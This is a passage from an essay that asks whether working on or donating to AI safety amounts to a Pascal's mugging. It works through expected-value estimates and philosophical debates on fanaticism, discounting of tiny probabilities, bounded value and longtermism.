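A post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026 made the same point with a story. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he reminds you how many people's fates depend on the coin. When you complain that this is a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. He is right about the 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the probability that matters is the chance that handing it over would change the result.

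Alexander's reply has a serious gap. Every survey cited so far in this section, like the one he used in 2015, estimates the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but a person deciding whether to donate or change careers needs to know the probability that doing so would help prevent one.

Alexander did not conclude that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. He argued that the outcome is still undecided and that most readers are at most four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company, so their chance of making a difference is far higher than in the stranger's case. This argument is not very convincing as it stands, because the same acquaintances connect a reader to every other political cause, and influence weakens with each introduction. It gives a reason to reject absurdly small probabilities, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

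The gap is smaller when the question is what a government should do. Another participant in the discussion said that people who point to the high risk are usually arguing about public policy and assume that determined action by a country like the United States could reduce it. If so, a 10% danger is hard to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging.

### Many small contributions

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. On average, each has changed it by

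(0.10 − 0.09) / 10,000 = 0.000001

or one in a million. With 8 billion people now alive, that is worth 8,000 lives in expectation for each worker, and 80 million for the whole group. The calculation includes nobody who has yet to be born, so it doesn't depend on the astronomical numbers that Matthews objected to.

The expected benefit depends on the work being useful. If the 10,000 people achieve nothing, they save no lives, however high the risk is. They could also do harm. If there is a 60% chance that they lower the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance that they raise it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to a fifth of what it was, or 1,600 lives each. At even odds it is zero, and if they are more likely to raise the risk than lower it, it would be better if they all did something else.

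This is a realistic worry. Matthews feared that AI safety research would speed up AI, and a commenter on the April 2026 post observed that most people in the field think some of its respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. Carey replied to Matthews that the field also includes forecasting and political persuasion, and that it would be odd if all of these approaches backfired. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much good the successful ones do.

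Alexander gave no figure for this in 2015, but in *My AI Opinions* he estimates that a really good alignment team (one working to make an AI's goals match ours), with years of time and plenty of computing power, would make catastrophe 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre team rushed by its company. If it took a thousand people to make that difference, a number he doesn't give, each would on average reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 5,000. This is only one person's guess, but it is the right kind of estimate for answering the objection.

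A small donation is a harder case. If the effort in the illustration cost $10 billion, a $1,000 gift would pay for a ten-millionth of it and lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That reduction is a hundred million times Matthews's higher guess of 10^-17, and it would save eight lives in expectation. But Brennan thinks people reasoning about probabilities start to confuse themselves at about one in a billion.

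One in a million isn't obviously too small to act on. In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Carey quotes Robert Wiblin, a speaker at the conference Matthews attended, who put a volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss campaign volunteering simply because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though critics may say that the candidates are too alike or the chance is too small.

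A post on the Effective Altruism Forum adds examples from safety engineering. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for them before every take-off, although skipping one briefing would hardly ever matter. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of one hitting Earth is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

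These comparisons show that long odds alone don't make something a Pascal's mugging, but not that AI safety work has similar odds. Wiblin could start from past vote totals and the number of campaigners, and airlines have records of millions of flights. No comparable data supports the one-percentage-point reduction in the illustration.

Some people also object more to low odds when they have to commit more. One forum user estimated that a typical AI safety worker lowers existential risk by about 50 in a million or less, and thought odds that low were too Pascalian to justify a career, though not too Pascalian to justify voting. Others replied that nobody would call a lottery with a one in 20,000 chance of winning too Pascalian if the prize were good enough. Wanting a career that is likely to achieve something is a reasonable preference about one's own life, but a donor deciding whether to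 fund the work need not share it.

The size of each person's contribution also depends on how many people share the work. Suppose the field doubles to 20,000 people and achieves the same total reduction in risk, so that each person's share is one in two million. If everyone used a form of probability discounting that ignores chances below one in a million, all 20,000 could decline to do the work, and 80 million more people would die in expectation. One commenter on the April 2026 post argued from a similar case that a group of altruists should not reject each small contribution when together they would make a large difference.

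The mugger has no such defence. If 10,000 people each pay a different mugger, and each mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his word, the chance that any of the muggers does so is at most one in a trillion.

A person deciding alone still controls only one share of the effort, and the ten-thousandth researcher may add much less than the average. The comparison with voting and aviation also holds only if the whole effort has a decent chance of working, and none of the surveys measured that chance.

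## What follows if the chance of making a difference is tiny after all?

One in a million was only an illustration, and the real chance that one person working on AI safety makes a difference could be far lower. Alexander replies that the odds aren't tiny, so his reply doesn't help someone who investigates and concludes that they are. Philosophers have studied that situation, mostly without mentioning AI, by asking whether a large enough benefit can make up for any odds, however low.

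Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certain but smaller good. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a gamble that gives V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value without a limit on how good things can get has to agree, because V only needs to be larger than v/ε. If the certain option saves one life and the gamble has a 10^-17 chance of success, the gamble is better if success would save more than 10^17 lives. Most people find this absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to avoid.

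### Fifty thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and removes a thousandth of the remaining probability, so after n trades you have a ticket for 10^n years that works with probability 0.999^n.

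An hour and 50,000 trades later, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is about 2 × 10^-22. The ticket fails, and you die that night.

Each trade looked worth making, but together they leave you giving up a year of life for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that you should make every trade, which is nearly the same thing as fanaticism. A timid theory implies that you should reject at least one, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning it. The only other way out is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One could then say that every ticket is better than the one before it, but that the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to deny transitivity,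 but they think it fair to take the idea more seriously given how bad the alternatives are.

Another of their examples makes timidity harder to accept, even though it may sound like common sense. A machine will save 1,000 lives if someone draws the golden ticket in a raffle, which has a 10% chance of happening. An engineer offers to change the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999, which is clearly better. She then offers 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails, and keeps going, each time multiplying the lives saved by ten and subtracting one from the number saved if it fails, with the same failure rate. After a thousand changes, the machine saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original machine, and therefore that at least one of the changes did not make it better.

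### Wilkinson's argument and Russell's reply

Wilkinson's main argument is that people who reject fanaticism must make choices they know they would reverse if they learned more. Suppose you think that saving v lives for certain is at least as good as a gamble with a tiny chance ε of saving any number, however large. The total value of the world also includes things you can't affect, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Historians know little about that.

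The two options can be compared by how likely each is to reach a given level of total value. Saving v lives for certain helps reach that level only if the world would otherwise have fallen short by v or less. The gamble has a chance ε of making up almost any shortfall. If your uncertainty about the Indus Valley is spread widely enough, the gamble is more likely to reach every level. For a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million gamble, Wilkinson's condition is that your uncertainty follows a bell-like curve with very fat tails and a spread of at least a million lives' worth of value. A principle called stochastic dominance, which few decision theorists dispute, then implies that the gamble is better.

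But suppose you spent years on research and learned exactly how good life in the Indus Valley had been. Whatever you found, you would again judge the gamble no better than the sure thing. So you must prefer the gamble today while knowing that any discovery would change your mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. You could avoid it by saying that the right choice depends on what actually happened in the Indus Valley or ancient Egypt, but he thinks that is worse.

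Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics have the same problem. They must accept that some gambles are better than any of their possible outcomes. The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble, which has a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and an expected-value maximiser would rather play than take any particular prize. Suppose X and Y are two independent gambles of this kind, and Y's prizes are slightly better. Y must be the better choice. But once you learn how many lives Y would save, the number is finite, so you would rather have X. A fanatic therefore also prefers Y while knowing that learning its outcome, whatever it is, would change their mind.

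So Wilkinson's premises contradict one another, and the argument can't be sound. Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. A weaker principle, which rules out this sort of regret only when there are finitely many things one might learn, is compatible with fanaticism. Combined with several other assumptions, it even supports fanaticism about either very good or very bad outcomes. Russell thinks every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. The devil's trades do not rely on the principle that leads to the contradiction, so they are now the better argument for fanaticism.

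A person could accept that a tiny chance of some enormous finite life beats a sure good, but Beckstead and Thomas show that the same chance of an infinite life must then beat it too, which brings back Pascal's original wager. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants can build a finite utopia or look for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are fanatics, who accept such long-shot bets, they will probably devote almost all their resources to the search, even as they grow more certain that it will fail.

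Even a fanatic may get no answer from expected value theory. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a spread of possible futures so wide that their expected value is undefined. If so, expected value theory on its own never ranks one real option above another. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to multiply 10^52 future lives by the chance that a donation will save them.

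### Ignoring tiny chances

The most direct alternative is probability discounting, which means treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton (2019) proposes it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Its effect depends on where one sets the threshold. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, interviewed in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, gives Monton's threshold as one in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16.

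Matthews's higher guess for the effect of a $1,000 gift to MIRI, 10^-17, is fifty times smaller than Monton's threshold. The gift is therefore worthless under Monton's rule, even with 10^52 lives at stake. Whether 10^-17 or 10^-65 is closer to the truth doesn't matter, because both count as zero. But if a worker lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, that reduction is two billion times the threshold. Under Monton's rule, we would ignore anyone who defends AI safety with Matthews's numbers but have no reason to ignore that worker.

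In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, and the mathematician Condorcet proposed a threshold of about one in 145,000. Either of these stricter thresholds would reduce the worker's contribution to nothing. But Buffon's would also dismiss the risks that justify ordinary precautions. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* guesses that failing to look both ways before crossing a road carries a risk of about eight in a million. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, likewise finds it difficult to dismiss mainstream work on the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

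Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting tiny probabilities does not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future. One possible reason is that a threshold excludes only the probabilities below it, and above it the number of lives at stake still counts in full. One in a million times 10^52 lives is 10^46 lives, so global poverty would still look like a rounding error. To get the combined chance below Monton's threshold, a sceptic would have to put the odds of such a vast future ever existing below one in 2 billion. Discounting therefore answers Matthews's wizard example, since the wizard had almost no chance of telling the truth, but it does not answer his complaint that concern for future people leaves no room for anyone else.

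Ignoring tiny probabilities also causes problems. Suppose the devil offers an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and someone who ignored every one of them would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range, the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties. But the repaired rule still gives bizarre answers near the threshold. Under it, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting either leads to conclusions as fanatical as the ones it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences.

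A threshold is also hard to apply when the probability is a guess. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates low objective chances, like those in a fair lottery, from low estimates that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Estimates of what a donation does for AI safety are clearly the second kind. Someone who thinks the $1,000 gift has a one in a billion chance of making a difference will count that chance in full, and someone who agrees with Matthews will ignore it, though neither has much evidence.

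### Capping the prize or doubting the promise

Someone who holds that value has a ceiling can also refuse the devil's offer without ignoring any probability. Beyond some point, extra years or lives add almost nothing, so accepting even slightly worse odds to get more of them is a bad trade. Russell points out that expected utility theory with a ceiling satisfies both stochastic dominance and the principle against predictable regret, while fanaticism cannot satisfy both.

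The drawback of a ceiling on value appears when outcomes are already very good. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. One gives you 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives you 10^80 years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and the first toss is better.

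A ceiling also makes the value of helping people depend on what has happened elsewhere. If enough wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world might already be near the ceiling, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would hardly matter. This is hard to believe, but Russell shows that it is difficult to completely ignore distant events that our choices don't affect. If only the number of happy lives matters, a general rule that such events never make a difference conflicts with stochastic dominance.

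For AI risk, a ceiling on how much an outcome can count would stop 10^52 future lives from outweighing everything else. Unless the ceiling were very low, the deaths of eight billion people would still not be trivial.

Someone who can't decide between these theories may not be able to compromise between them. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people also use expected utility to handle their moral uncertainty, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes their own preferences reckless. They have to add the theories' utilities together, and if one theory's utilities have no upper limit, neither does the total. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this may be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty that way.

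Another option is to dispute the probability rather than change how we value outcomes. If the probability that a promise will be kept falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, the expected value never becomes large. Bostrom's Pascal reasoned this way about money before the mugger offered him extra days of life. Under a strict version, the probability that you can affect N people, before you look at any evidence, is at most one in N.

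This answers the mugger's argument, but it does not refute fanaticism, which concerns what to choose once the probability is settled. It also makes some conclusions almost impossible to change with evidence. The claim that people today can affect 10^52 future lives would start with a probability of 10^-52, and evidence that made it 10^20 times as likely would raise it only to 10^-32. No realistic discovery in astronomy or engineering could make the claim believable.

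Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, adds a friend, Arnauld, to Bostrom's dialogue, who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates. This is good advice because tiny probabilities are hard to estimate and small errors can reverse the decision. Pascal should have kept his wallet if the true chance that the mugger would keep his word was more than a hundred times lower than Pascal guessed, and nobody can tell two such numbers apart by introspection.

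### Future people and people now alive

Whether the case for AI risk relies on any of this depends on whose lives we count. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, roughly the view that what matters most about our choices today is their effect on the far future. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, they consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism, and they respond partly by citing Wilkinson to suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance. Russell's reply weakens that response.

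Greaves and MacAskill also compare acting on one-in-a-million odds to wearing a seatbelt or helmet, which nobody calls fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the point about seatbelts but denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices at those odds. The distinction is reasonable, since wearing a seatbelt is a trivial sacrifice compared with devoting a career to a cause.

An argument that counts only people now alive avoids much of this difficulty because it limits the lives at stake to about eight billion. A chance of making a difference below one in eight billion then saves less than one life in expectation, and nobody can make up for worse odds by claiming that more lives are at stake. If a $1,000 gift has Matthews's 10^-17 chance of making a difference, it saves less than a ten-millionth of a life in expectation.

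That is far worse than what the money could do elsewhere. Wilkinson cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of one young child for about every $3,710 it receives, so $1,000 prevents roughly 0.27 of a death. To do as well, a $1,000 gift to AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 30 billion, which is still nearly 70,000 times Monton's threshold. A donor who counts only people now alive would therefore reject a long shot as poor value well before having to decide whether its probability was small enough to ignore.

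Alexander makes a version of this argument in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, which he published on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2022. Effective altruists were increasingly presenting their work as longtermism, in names such as the Long-Term Future Fund, but Alexander preferred to talk about existential risk. He thought this would focus objections on whether there is really a high chance that everyone will die soon, rather than on whether anyone knows how our actions will affect the year 30,000. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* similarly holds that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

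Alexander was not abandoning future people, whose numbers he had defended in 2015. The newsletter Future Matters summarised his worry as that longtermism might be a worse brand, though not necessarily a worse philosophy. But his preferred framing also works better for anyone who distrusts tiny odds, because it needs neither 10^52 lives nor fanaticism.

This argument requires the catastrophe to come soon enough to kill people who are alive today. It also has the same gap as Alexander's 2015 reply, because someone who agrees that everyone may well die soon, but believes Matthews's figure of 10^-17 for a $1,000 gift, should still spend the money on malaria nets.
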